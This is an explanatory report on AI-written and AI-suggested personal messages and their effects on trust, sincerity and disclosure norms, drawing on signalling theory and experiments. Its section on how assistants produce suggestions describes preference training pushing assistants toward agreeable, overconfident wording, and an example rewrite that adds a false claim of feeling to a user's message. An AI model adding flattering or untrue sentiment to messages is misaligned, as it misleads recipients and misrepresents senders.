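# AI-written and AI-suggested personal messages: effects on trust, sincerity and social norms

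## What AI-mediated communication is

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system changes, extends or writes messages on someone's behalf. Examples include a phone correcting a misspelt text, a mail program offering a ready-made reply, and a chatbot composing a whole letter of condolence. For decades, research on email and texting assumed that the technology carried the message, the sender chose the words, and the recipient knew this and could judge the sender by them. Researchers now want to know how that judgement changes when software may have supplied some or all of the words, and how this affects the people making it.

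The standard definition, from Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), covers mediated communication between people in which a computational agent acts on behalf of one of them "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to reach some communicative or interpersonal goal. This includes autocorrect and machine translation, but not chats with Siri or Alexa, because neither represents another person. The definition also excludes news feeds, spam filters and friend suggestions. These also shape who hears what from whom, but Hancock and colleagues judged that including them would make the field too large to study.

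In this report, the sender is the person in whose name a message goes out, the recipient is the person who reads it, and the assistant is the AI system that suggests, rewrites or composes it.

### Levels of help

AI help varies in its medium (text, voice or video) and in the impression it aims to create, such as attractiveness or trustworthiness, among other ways. Of the dimensions that Hancock and colleagues list, the two that matter most for personal messages are magnitude (how much of the message the AI changes) and autonomy (how far the AI acts without the sender's supervision).

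Suppose that Maya forgot her friend Tom's birthday on Tuesday and remembers on Thursday.

| Level of help | What Maya does | What Tom reads |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | Types "Hapy birthday Tom, sorry its late, horrible week" | The same words, correctly spelt |
| Smart reply | Gets a text from Tom ("Forget something on Tuesday?") and taps one of three ready-made answers | "Oh no, so sorry! Happy birthday!" |
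| Rewriting for tone | Types her own message and asks for a warmer version | "Happy birthday, Tom! I'm so sorry this is late. It's been a rough week, but I've been thinking of you." |
| Full draft | Types "funny late birthday text for Tom" and sends the result | Four sentences and a joke about being fashionably late |
| Assistant that answers by itself | Gives the assistant permission, some weeks earlier, to handle her messages | A greeting that Maya has never seen, then answers to whatever he writes back |

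These levels form only a rough scale. A smart reply is shorter than a rewritten message, but the machine writes every word of it, while Maya still chooses whether to send, change or ignore it. In the example, the rewrite added a false claim that Maya had been thinking of Tom, even though rewriting looks like a more modest kind of help. In the last row, the AI's autonomy increases sharply. Hancock and colleagues foresaw automated birthday wishes and online dating conversations that run with little supervision.

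Experimenters usually reduce this range to two or three conditions. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed people a text by a man called JT and told them either that JT wrote it alone, that he used an AI tool to refine and present his thoughts, or that an AI tool wrote it without any help or oversight from him. The second condition resembles rewriting, and the third is close to the assistant that answers by itself. Neither describes a draft that the machine writes and the sender reads, trims and approves, so anyone applying such results to everyday messages has to guess where that kind of draft belongs.

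People can also use AI to plan a message without including any machine-made words in it. Maya might ask a chatbot whether to admit that she forgot or to blame the post, get the advice to admit it and propose dinner, and then write the text herself. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people who had used AI this way. They call it AI-guided communication, a term from earlier work by Meng and colleagues. It differs from AI-mediated communication in that the AI works on the strategy while the person keeps control of the wording. If Maya copied even one sentence from the advice, however, her message would fit the 2020 definition of AI-mediated communication, and Tom could not tell the difference.

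### How an assistant produces a suggestion

Today's assistants run on large language models. *Human 2.0?*, a review of psychological research on AI (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026), describes these as systems that developers train on vast amounts of text and then fine-tune for tasks such as conversation. The model receives Maya's request and whatever else the product passes along, such as earlier messages in the thread and the maker's instructions. It then calculates how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces "I've been thinking of you" because late birthday messages often contain that phrase, and no step in the procedure checks whether it is true of Maya.

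Fine-tuning usually includes training on human preferences, in which people mark the better of two answers to the same request. The developer uses many such choices to build a scoring model, which gives each answer a number r, set so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The probability is one half when the scores are equal and rises towards one as A's lead grows. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. This rewards any trait that sways the raters even slightly across many comparisons. Warm, agreeable answers are pleasant to read, and confident ones sound competent, though raters often cannot quickly check whether the confidence is deserved. The assistant therefore drifts towards more agreeable and confident language, even when nobody has asked for it. Unlike Tom, the raters don't know Maya, so they can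 judge whether a message reads well but hardly whether it is what she would say.

Preference training cannot be the whole explanation for the cheerfulness, though. Hancock and colleagues report that Hohenstein and Jung found smart replies in text messaging to be overly positive ("sounds great!") in 2018, years before preference training became standard for chatbots. Newer systems also tend to be positive. In one experiment that Vannoy and colleagues describe, a chatbot mirrored people's feelings but answered negative remarks in slightly more positive language, and people's own replies gradually became more positive too.

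### Products and usage

All but the last of Maya's options now take only a tap or two. Sahebi and colleagues note that Google and Microsoft have built AI writing help into their mail services, and that Facebook and X offer it for posts. Gmail's version, Help me write, turns a short request into a draft, and Copilot does the same in Outlook. Apple's Writing Tools, released in 2024, can proofread a text or rewrite it in a friendlier or more professional tone almost anywhere the user can type. WhatsApp added a rewriting function, Writing Help, in 2025.

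Estimates of how many people use such features vary a good deal depending on who asks and how. In February 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 2,442 US adults what they had done in the past month with the AI built into their messaging apps. Sixty-seven percent had not used it. Thirteen percent had used it to rewrite or edit a message, 13% to draft one from scratch and 8% to generate suggested replies. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, 22% had used it for rewriting. The 8% may be too low, because people who tap a ready-made "Sounds good!" may not think of it as using AI.

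A second poll, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), surveyed 1,082 adult US citizens in April. One in five had used AI to write an email to someone, and 52% said they would not consider it. More than half (54%) never used AI to help them write. Of those who did, 45% had used it to reword sentences or phrases, 22% had let it write entire documents or messages that they then edited and sent, and 14%, or about 6% of everyone polled, had sent such texts without editing. Some of those unedited texts will have been for work. Asking AI for advice is at least as common as having it draft messages, with 25% having asked about a personal matter. Using it for emotional support is rarer, at one in ten US adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026).

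Verasight's *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations* (2025) reports a much higher figure, with 45% of US adults using AI to write or edit personal messages, emails or social media posts in the summer of 2025. Its question is broader, which accounts for some of the gap, but Verasight also probably reached an unusually AI-friendly group. Only 10% of its 993 respondents said they did not use AI in their personal lives, whereas Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 51% of US adults did not use chatbots at all half a year later. Chatbots are only one kind of AI, but the difference is wide enough that the 45% is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

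Company records show how people use chatbots without relying on what they remember or admit. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025 and found that writing was among the three most common topics. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. A summary of the study, United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that writing had fallen from 36% to 24% of messages, and that in two thirds of writing requests users asked the assistant to edit, critique or translate their own text. ChatGPT has since grown to more than 1 billion users, and writing is still a leading use, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Editing is also common at work, making up almost a quarter of all use of Microsoft's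 office chatbot in *AI in the Enterprise* (2026).

These records do not separate a note to a friend from a cover letter. The evidence on personal messages comes from polls, all of them American, and some reporting. In dating, the most common use of AI is drafting messages to possible partners and interpreting theirs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Chatbots Hit The Dating Scene, Becoming The Lovelorn’s Modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press story. Together, the evidence suggests that a minority of people in the United States have AI compose personal messages, though the practice is no longer unusual, and that people more often ask AI to improve what they have written themselves.

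### Trust, sincerity and social norm

Studies define trust more narrowly than everyday speech does, and most measure it with ratings. Sahebi and colleagues asked participants to rate how dependable, honest, reliable, sincere and trustworthy JT seemed, each on a scale from 1 to 7, and combined the five answers. Other researchers measure behaviour, for example in a trust game. One person sends real money to another, the experimenter multiplies the sum, and the second person decides how much to give back. The amount sent is the measure of trust. Because a rating puts no money at risk, the two measures can give different results.

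Sincerity is the recipient's judgement that the sender means and feels what the message says. It was one of the five items in the trust rating just described, so a fall in "trust" can partly reflect a fall in perceived sincerity. Sahebi and colleagues also measured something close to it separately, as authenticity, with statements such as "This content suggests that JT stands by what they believe in". Such statements suit JT's text, which argued for remote work, but they don't measure whether the sender seems to feel anything, which also matters to someone receiving an apology or a birthday message.

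A social norm is a shared expectation about what people do or ought to do. Researchers often study norms by asking individuals for their own opinions. Participants in the JT study rated how important it is, in general, to disclose the use of AI in writing, with an average of 5.40 out of 7. This question measured private attitudes. A norm also requires people to believe that others share their view and would disapprove of a breach, which a single question of this kind does not establish. Expectations for personal messages may not have settled yet. Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, quoted in ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), expects norms about when AI is appropriate to emerge as more people adopt it.

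### How to read the experiments

Sahebi and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to read one of six versions of JT's text (three accounts of who wrote it, each as a work email or a social media post). People who dislike AI should then be spread about evenly across the groups, so any difference in ratings should come from the version rather than the readers. This is less reliable if some groups later lose more participants than others. The researchers excluded everyone who could not correctly say who had written the text, which removed 4.1% of those told that JT wrote it alone and 22.3% of those told that an AI did. They therefore repeated the analysis with all 642 participants instead of the remaining 547, and the findings held.

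Researchers preregister a study by publicly filing their predictions and analysis plan before they collect data. This keeps them from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked, and it makes failed predictions visible. Sahebi and colleagues had predicted that readers would trust a work email more than a social media post, but they reported no significant difference overall.

A statistically significant result, one that chance alone would rarely produce, can still be tiny. A standardised effect size measures how large the result is, in units that can be compared across studies with different scales. The most common, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. The average rating for the importance of disclosure was 5.40, which is 1.40 points above the neutral midpoint of 4, and the standard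 deviation was 1.45, so d is about 0.96. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Studies that compare three or more groups often report partial eta squared instead. This is roughly the share of the variation in answers explained by differences between the groups, after setting aside other factors in the design. Sahebi and colleagues call a value of 0.01 small, 0.08 medium and 0.19 large.

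The JT study is a vignette experiment, in which participants judge an invented situation. The method's strength is that everyone reads the same email and only the line about its author changes. But that line is also the most noticeable thing on the page, and senders rarely include one in ordinary life. Unlike Tom, who has known Maya for years, the participants had never met JT, did not have to answer him and lost nothing if they misjudged him.

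In a live experiment, people write or receive actual messages. Vannoy and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which some participants got AI suggestions while replying to people seeking emotional support. The researchers could examine what participants wrote instead of asking what they would have written. However, live experiments give researchers less control. Once an assistant has changed the text, a recipient may be reacting to the new wording or to the knowledge that a machine was involved, and researchers can separate these effects only by varying the two independently. Live experiments also tend to pair strangers for a few minutes, which is more realistic than a vignette but still unlike communication between friends.

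## Why the effort behind a message matters to its reader

Readers judge a personal message partly by the effort they think went into it. A long letter of condolence comforts because of what it says, but also because someone who did not care probably would not have written it. Economists call such an act a costly signal, meaning one that is evidence of a quality because people who lack that quality would find the act too burdensome. If an AI assistant makes the letter easy to write, the letter may no longer be evidence that the sender cares.

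### Signalling theory

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how education can help employers judge ability, which they cannot see before hiring. In Spence's example, education adds nothing to a worker's output, but one group of workers produces twice as much as the other. That group also finds each unit of education half as costly, counting time and mental strain as well as money. If pay jumps at the right level of education, only the abler group finds it worth studying that long, so the employer can tell the groups apart. Spence's "critical assumption" is that the signal costs more to people who lack the quality. Workers need not intend their education as a signal, just as a friend who writes out of sympathy need not be trying to prove it.

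Suppose Tom's father has died, and each of Tom's friends would put in up to 5 units of effort to be believed to care. (The numbers are invented.) Writing a thoughtful letter takes a caring friend 2 units, because she has been thinking about Tom anyway, and an indifferent friend 8, because he has to force out every line. Only the caring friend writes, so Tom can safely take a letter as evidence of care.

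If an AI assistant reduces the effort of writing a letter to 1 for everyone, both kinds of friend write. If 60% of Tom's friends care about him, 60% of the letters come from friends who care, so getting a letter doesn't help Tom judge whether its sender cares. Even if he realizes this and treats each letter as only 60% likely to be sincere, a letter is still worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to its sender. That is more than the effort of 1, so nobody has a reason to stop. The caring friend now gains 2 instead of 3, although she does less work. She can't stop writing, because Tom would think she didn't care.

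Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) point out in *Undermining Mental Proof* that how much a reader can infer from the effort behind a message depends on how AI changes the difference in effort between writers who mean it and writers who don't. If AI makes writing equally easy for everyone, effort no longer signals sincerity, but if it halves the effort for both groups, some of the signal remains.

| Situation | Cost to a caring friend | Cost to an indifferent friend | Who writes | Share of letters from caring friends |
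|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 8 | Caring friends only | 100% |
| AI halves both costs | 1 | 4 | All caring friends, three in eight indifferent ones | 80% |
| AI makes costs equal | 1 | 1 | Everyone | 60% |

In the middle row, 60 caring and 15 indifferent friends out of 100 write, so 60 of the 75 letters (80%) are sincere. A letter is then worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, which equals the effort it takes an indifferent friend to write one. If more indifferent friends wrote, Tom would believe letters less, and some of those friends would stop writing.

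Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds similar mixed outcomes in a model of applicants who can buy AI help. The better applicants can also respond to easy imitation by producing something much more elaborate, and the extra work can outweigh what AI saved them. A caring friend might likewise write four pages where one was once enough. This helps only while writing at length is still easier for her than for an indifferent friend.

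A signal can also be informative when it takes everyone the same effort but benefits some people more than others. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, an evolutionary model of guilt and apology, gives the example of two people who have each stolen a cupcake. One wants a long friendship with the baker, and the other plans to steal again tomorrow and would soon have to apologise again. If apologising takes 2 units of effort, and forgiveness is worth 5 of the same units to the first person and 1 to the second, only the first apologises. If an AI assistant reduces the effort to 0.5, both apologise, and the baker can no longer tell them apart by their apologies.

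Job applications provide field evidence that written effort can be a useful signal and can lose that value once language models are widely used. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before language models were widely used, an application one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, with bids running from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted job completion. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without any written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

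Friendship differs from this market in two ways. Spence's model covers people who apply so rarely that they have no reputation to protect, whereas Tom has known Maya for years and has better evidence about her than one letter. Employers also find out later how good their hires are and can correct their beliefs about what a signal is worth. Tom may never learn who wrote his letters, so he could go on trusting them long after they have stopped being informative.

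### Mental proof

Wojtowicz and DeDeo treat costly signalling as one of two ways to give "mental proof", an observable action that certifies something unobservable about a person's mind. People need such proof when others have reason to doubt their word. Mental effort can provide it because people have limited attention and cannot buy more. When someone thinks about a friend's troubles, they have less attention for everything else.

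In cryptography, a proof of knowledge lets one party convince another that she knows something by doing what would be practically impossible without that knowledge. A good procedure must let someone who has the knowledge always convince the checker, and almost never let someone who lacks it do so.

Suppose Maya told a story about Tom's divorce at dinner and now wants to apologise. "I'm sorry if I upset you" doesn't show that she understands what she did wrong. "I shouldn't have told that in front of your sister, because you hadn't told her yet" takes ten seconds to type, but Maya could hardly have written it without understanding her mistake. That understanding also gives Tom some reason to think she could avoid repeating it.

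Mental proof differs from an account based on effort alone, in which a sentence that takes ten seconds to write is weak evidence whatever it contains. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that a good apology must show both an understanding of the offence and effort. If Maya misunderstands the offence, her apology fails however hard she worked on it. Even an accurate apology fails if it looks offhand, because Tom also wants to know that she values the friendship enough to change.

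AI can save effort on almost any message, but it can fake knowledge only if it has the facts or can guess them. A chatbot has no information about Tom's sister unless Maya mentions her, and Maya would mention her only if she had already seen the problem. An assistant that can read years of their messages might find the problem without Maya's help. The case is less clear if Maya asks a chatbot why Tom is angry, gets the right answer and takes it to heart. She then has the understanding that her apology shows, although she did not reach it alone.

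Costly signalling cannot fully explain why apologies work. *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* takes the strict view that merely saying "I'm sorry" demands too little to count as a costly signal, while paying compensation can count. But in an experiment described in *Sorries seem to have the harder words*, a research assistant's mistakes made participants do badly on a task, and those who received an apology from her felt better and behaved less aggressively towards her. This was true even when she apologised in private and their poor evaluation stood. Apologies that demand more of the person making them do seem more sincere, but people evidently give some credit to words that anyone could say.

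Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect mental proof to matter most where people cannot establish trust in other ways, such as early in a romance or between strangers online. Close friends can usually rely on their history, but an apology is an exception because it follows an offense that has weakened their trust.

### Greeting cards, ghostwriters and poor writers

Long before chatbots, people sent each other greeting cards with words written by someone else. *Understanding Authenticity in Commercial Sentiment* (West, 2018) draws on interviews with 50 American card buyers, mostly women, conducted between 2002 and 2005. Many saw no conflict between a printed verse and a sincere feeling. One said that a card shows "you've cared enough to buy it, to address it, and to mail it". Another might look at twenty cards before choosing, and a third refused to buy cards at the drugstore because it was too convenient.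 Most of the old cards that West found in archives had little handwriting beyond a greeting and a signature. *Valentine Cards May Be Cliched and Stereotypical, But They Show True Feelings* (Ohio State News) reports on another archive study, in which Shank found that, apart from signing a card, senders most often marked it by underlining key words in the printed text, and concluded that the senders meant those words.

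Greeting cards show that a message can be sincere without original wording. They are weaker evidence that AI will do no harm, because West's buyers defended cards by pointing to effort. Buyers no longer composed the message, but they still chose and posted the card, and the recipient could see that they had. A chatbot removes much of that work too. A printed card also makes its origin obvious, whereas Tom may assume that Maya wrote every word of her text. Paper cards once seemed lazy compared with letters, but they came to look caring when electronic cards arrived. AI may likewise make a clumsy text that someone typed unaided look caring.

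Ghostwriters are a closer parallel, since they can also stay hidden. But price and availability once limited their use, so someone who received a birthday message had little reason to suspect one. Readers also cared who had done the work when they could guess. *Sincerity Begets Business* reports a field experiment in which an online shop put different thank-you letters in customers' parcels and researchers tracked 2,000 customers for six months. Handwritten letters brought more customers back than no letter, while printed letters and photocopies of handwritten ones did not. Letters in ugly handwriting worked best. Follow-up laboratory studies suggested that this was because people took neat calligraphy for the work of a hired copyist and ugly writing for the seller's own. A hired copyist costs money, so expense alone does not explain the results. People wanted the effort to be the seller's,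 and they seem unlikely to care less about this when the message comes from a friend.

A different objection is that the reader learns something from the fact that a message was sent at all. Maya still has to remember Tom's loss and decide to write. Suppose this takes a caring friend 0.5 units of effort and an indifferent one 6, on top of the 1 unit for writing with AI. The totals are 1.5 and 7, so again only the caring friend writes. On these numbers, AI drafting does no damage as long as the sender has to start the process. An assistant that tracks the calendar and sends messages by itself removes this effort too, which makes autonomy a bigger threat than the quality of the prose.

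The most serious difficulty for the view that effort shows caring is that writing may be hard for reasons unrelated to caring. Suppose that 20 of Tom's 60 caring friends are poor writers, for whom a letter takes 7 units of effort. Without AI, they stay silent like the 40 indifferent friends, and Tom wrongly concludes that they don't care either. An AI assistant would let those 20 write to him. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing help for online mental health support, makes this point about people who want to comfort a stranger but cannot find the words or don't know how to begin. Some of the effort that AI removes was only keeping them from taking part. But *PeerPen* also found that participants who liked the AI-assisted replies doubted that the helper had really engaged with the person in distress.

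Using AI does not always mean making less effort. According to Ohio State University, Bingjie Liu's research shows that people often work harder at refining AI-assisted messages than at writing alone. Most of the people Wan and Hwang interviewed would see a partner's use of AI advice as a sign of commitment. A few thought it perfunctory or a shortcut, although all of them had sought such advice themselves. One interviewee almost cried when she learned that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. She may have been touched because her mother had plainly gone out of her way, but a recipient who sees only a finished message has no such evidence of effort.

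### Predictions that experiments can test

Suppose Maya tells Tom that a chatbot helped with her letter. If the letter's value depends on her effort, he should value it slightly less if the chatbot corrected her spelling and much less if it wrote a full draft. If the value depends on her knowledge of him, a full draft should keep much of it when the letter contains details that only Maya could have supplied. If it depends on her choice to send the letter, telling Tom about the chatbot should do little harm. Six experiments by Claessens, Veitch and Everett with almost 4,000 British participants, summarised in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, support the importance of effort. Participants took a lack of effort as a sign of caring less, and judged AI use most harshly for tasks such as love letters and apologies, even when the person was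 open about it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) supports the view that AI help weakens the evidence of a sender's warmth rather than making the sender seem cold.

If readers reason as signalling theory assumes, suspicion of AI use should also reduce trust in people who don't use it. A reader will trust every letter a little less, and the more senders he thinks are using an assistant, the less he will trust each one. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, express this as a weighted average of the impressions he would form if he knew that the sender had or hadn't used AI. They contrast this with the possibility that readers don't think about AI unless something prompts them. In that case, Maya's AI-written letter would keep its full value until someone revealed that she had used AI, and signalling theory would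 describe what readers ought to infer rather than what they do infer.

Comparing help from a chatbot with help from a person can show whether readers mind the lost effort or the use of AI itself. If Tom minds the lost effort, a letter drafted by Maya's sister should disappoint him about as much as one drafted by a chatbot, but if he objects to AI itself, the sister's letter should disappoint him less. In an experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), Liu and colleagues asked 208 people to imagine a close friend offering support, giving advice or celebrating a birthday. Participants thought the friend had made less effort, and were less satisfied with the friendship, when the friend used AI than when the friend acted alone. The results for help from another person did not differ significantly from those for AI help on either measure.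 This favours the effort explanation, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference because it had only about 70 people for each kind of help.

Recipients may also turn to signals that AI cannot yet easily produce. In Vaccari's model, the most efficient way for more capable applicants to stand out is to rely first on evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial, and to add more impressive writing only if that evidence is not enough to deter imitators. Between friends, the equivalents might be handwriting, phone calls and shared memories. Which of these should gain value depends on whether readers look for effort or for knowledge. Copying out a chatbot's letter by hand takes time, so it should still impress a reader who looks for effort, but it doesn't show understanding. Mentioning a shared memory, such as the night the car broke down outside Leeds,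 takes seconds but should impress a reader who looks for knowledge. A phone call offers both, since it takes up the caller's time and lets the other person ask something the caller has not prepared for.

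## Experiments on disclosure and trust in the sender

If readers value the effort behind a message, they should have less trust in a sender who admits to using AI. Researchers have tested this mostly with vignette experiments. Some of the earliest tests date from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and used Airbnb hosts' profiles.

### Airbnb hosts and the replicant effect

In *How the Perception that Profile Text was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to imagine choosing a host to stay with. Participants rated each host from 0 to 100 on three statements, including that the host "will not intentionally harm, overcharge, or scam me". Real hosts had written every profile, so any effect of AI had to come from what participants believed about the text.

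In the first experiment, half of the participants watched a ten-second video of an invented AI system that turned a Facebook page into a host profile, and were told that it had written all ten profiles they would see. The other half thought the hosts had written them. The average rating was 66.64 in both groups. Good profiles still rated higher than the others when participants thought AI had written them, although signalling theory would suggest that a good profile earns its host less credit in that case. One good profile averaged 78.3 among participants who thought the host had written it and 78.1 among those who thought the AI had.

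In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the others, but not which. Participants guessed who wrote each profile on a six-step scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated". Trust ratings were about 2.5 points lower for each step towards AI when the host's profile had seemed trustworthy in earlier research, and under 1 point lower when it had seemed untrustworthy. However, participants may have distrusted a host first and then guessed that AI wrote the profile.

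The researchers picked 30 new profiles in advance, 15 that other people had found machine-like and 15 that they had found human-like. When participants thought that hosts had written everything, the machine-like profiles scored slightly higher, at 71.1 against 69.3. They lost this advantage when participants believed the set mixed human-written and generated profiles. Compared with the control group, their score relative to the human-like profiles fell by 3.1 points if the profiles carried no labels, by 4.4 if a label marked them as generated, and by 5.0 if participants had to guess the author before rating the host.

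Jakesch and colleagues named this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. Readers distrust senders whose text they know or suspect to be AI-written, but only if they believe that other senders wrote their own. Distrust was no weaker when labels removed uncertainty about authorship, so that uncertainty doesn't explain the effect. The researchers suggest that readers draw conclusions about a host's character from AI use only when some hosts use it and others don't, because that is when AI use sets a host apart. One participant called AI-written profiles "a bit lazy" and wondered what else the hosts would be lazy about.

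The effect was small, at 4.4 points or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Nearly half of it came from higher ratings for the human-looking hosts, rather than lower ratings for the AI-labelled ones. Participants also did not have to book a room. But *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports that other researchers have since found the same kind of distrust in chats, online dating and email.

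### What senders lose by disclosing

In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people who disclosed their own AI use were trusted less, though they might have hoped for credit for honesty. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that trust fell in all 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

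Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed its output. In *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, a summary for the Mexican business school EGADE, Schilke and Reimann add that calling AI "just a tool" doesn't help either. Trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, which matters for disclosure laws, and whether or not readers already knew about the AI. Reduced effort alone can't easily explain that last result, because readers who already knew about the AI learn nothing new about effort from a disclosure.

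The researchers explain this distrust in terms of legitimacy, the perception that someone is acting appropriately for the setting. People expect professors to do their own grading and applicants to write their own applications. Disclosing AI use draws attention to a departure from that expectation, and the resulting disapproval leads to distrust. Honesty may still earn some trust, but not enough to make up for the trust lost by admitting AI use.

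In a follow-up reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some saw that ChatGPT had drafted it, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). Readers who saw the disclosure also found the director less committed and less authentic, and considered the director's way of working less typical.

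Schilke and Reimann use "commitment" to mean dedication to the job, including effort, so the legitimacy explanation partly includes the effort explanation. They propose that readers first notice something unusual and only then ask whether the sender cares and is sincere. The experiment can't confirm that order, because it measured these judgements without manipulating them separately. Not everyone objects to AI use, either. In a companion study, 76 of 130 people had concerns about an acquaintance who said she screened job applicants with ChatGPT.

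The 2025 experiments also compared disclosing AI use with having a third party expose it. People trusted a sender most when they saw no sign of AI, less when the sender disclosed it, and least when a third party revealed it, for instance with an AI detector. Schilke and Reimann therefore suggest in a University of Arizona essay, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), that disclosing AI use may still be the better policy.

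### The disclosure paradox

In the study by Sahebi and colleagues, 547 people read JT's argument for remote work, and the loss depended on the amount of AI help. The table gives average ratings out of 7. Authenticity means that JT seems to stand by his beliefs, and the last column shows how likely readers were to use the information to form their own opinions.

| Who wrote the text | Where it appeared | Trust in JT | Authenticity | Use of the information |
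|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT alone | Social media post | 5.59 | 5.75 | 5.20 |
| JT alone | Work email | 5.53 | 5.59 | 5.55 |
| JT, refined with AI | Social media post | 4.80 | 5.20 | 4.74 |
| JT, refined with AI | Work email | 5.38 | 5.39 | 5.46 |
| AI, without JT's oversight | Social media post | 4.15 | 4.36 | 4.30 |
| AI, without JT's oversight | Work email | 4.11 | 4.12 | 4.23 |

When AI wrote the text alone, trust in JT fell by about 1.4 points for both the social media post and the work email. When he had used AI to refine his own thoughts, trust fell by 0.79 points for the post but only 0.15 for the email, a drop that was not statistically significant. Authorship had a large overall effect on trust (partial eta squared 0.19).

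The same participants considered it important to disclose AI use. Sahebi and colleagues also asked how they would view a text if someone disclosed using AI to help write it. The average answer was 4.17, slightly more favourable than neutral. Sahebi and colleagues call the combination a disclosure paradox. People want others to disclose AI use and expect to react well, but then rate the sender lower, which gives senders a reason not to disclose.

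The contradiction is smaller than it seems. People can want disclosure and still mark down AI text, if they want the information so that they can judge what they read. Some participants gave this reason. Their poor forecasts of their own reactions also look less mistaken, because the forecast question was about someone who had help from AI, and in a work email such help reduced trust in JT little or not at all. Trust fell most when JT hadn't even supervised the text, which the question didn't cover. The mismatch between forecast and reaction is clearer for social media posts, where AI help did reduce trust.

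Sahebi and colleagues also inferred the paradox by comparing general opinions on disclosure with ratings from separate groups. Each participant read only one version, so the study can't show how many people would both demand disclosure and punish it.

### What changes the penalty

Senders usually lose more trust when they disclose more AI help, but the evidence conflicts on whether disclosing a little help reduces trust at all. In the JT study, trust barely fell for an email refined by AI, whereas Schilke and Reimann found a loss even for proofreading. Both results could be right if the effect of a little help is small. With roughly 90 readers for each version, the JT study would probably have detected a loss as large as the one for the dismissal letter, but could easily have missed one half that size.

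The purpose of a message may matter more than whether it is professional or private. The dismissal letter was also a work message, but someone losing a job wants evidence that a person thought about it, which a reader of an opinion on remote work can do without. Managers seem to recognize this difference. In *Delegating (or not) to machines* (2026), Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 2,507 participants on whether leaders would let an AI assistant talk to employees on their behalf. Leaders were reluctant, mainly because they felt they had to show care, and they were most reluctant when the issue was sensitive. The reluctance was specific to AI rather than to delegation in general. The earlier experiment on support from close friends found no such clear difference between AI and human help.

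Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make readers more forgiving. According to EGADE, neither general familiarity nor frequent use reduced the penalty, and people criticise others for using AI while using it themselves. The JT results also held when Sahebi and colleagues took experience with AI into account. Attitudes matter more, as the penalty was smaller, though still present, among people who felt positive about technology or thought AI was accurate.

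A detailed disclosure may reduce trust more than a brief one. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Questionnaire ratings of trust and decisions to subscribe fell only with the detailed version. Even the one-line disclosure made readers check sources more often, so it may have made them more cautious without lowering their trust ratings. The study was small and concerned journalism, where readers want to know whether the facts are right. A friend might welcome details that show how much of a letter was the sender's own.

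### Experiments that found no penalty

*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (Diamond, 2024) found no significant effect of AI labels on how people rated ordinary text messages. The 26 participants read 18 short messages, such as gossip, requests for advice and invitations to meet. A third of the messages carried a note that AI had helped, a third carried a note that it had not, and a third had no note. Participants rated each message from 0 to 10 on tone, clarity and how well the writer had conveyed the intended meaning. Messages with a note that AI had helped scored between 0.06 and 0.33 points lower than those with a note that it had not.

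Differences that small could be due to chance, but the experiment had too few participants to rule out a drop of about 0.8 points in clarity or intent. Most participants were students, largely in science and engineering, and may have been unusually comfortable with AI. Diamond also didn't ask whether they trusted the writer or thought the message sincere, and a reader can find a dinner invitation clear but still think less of a friend who needed a chatbot to write it.

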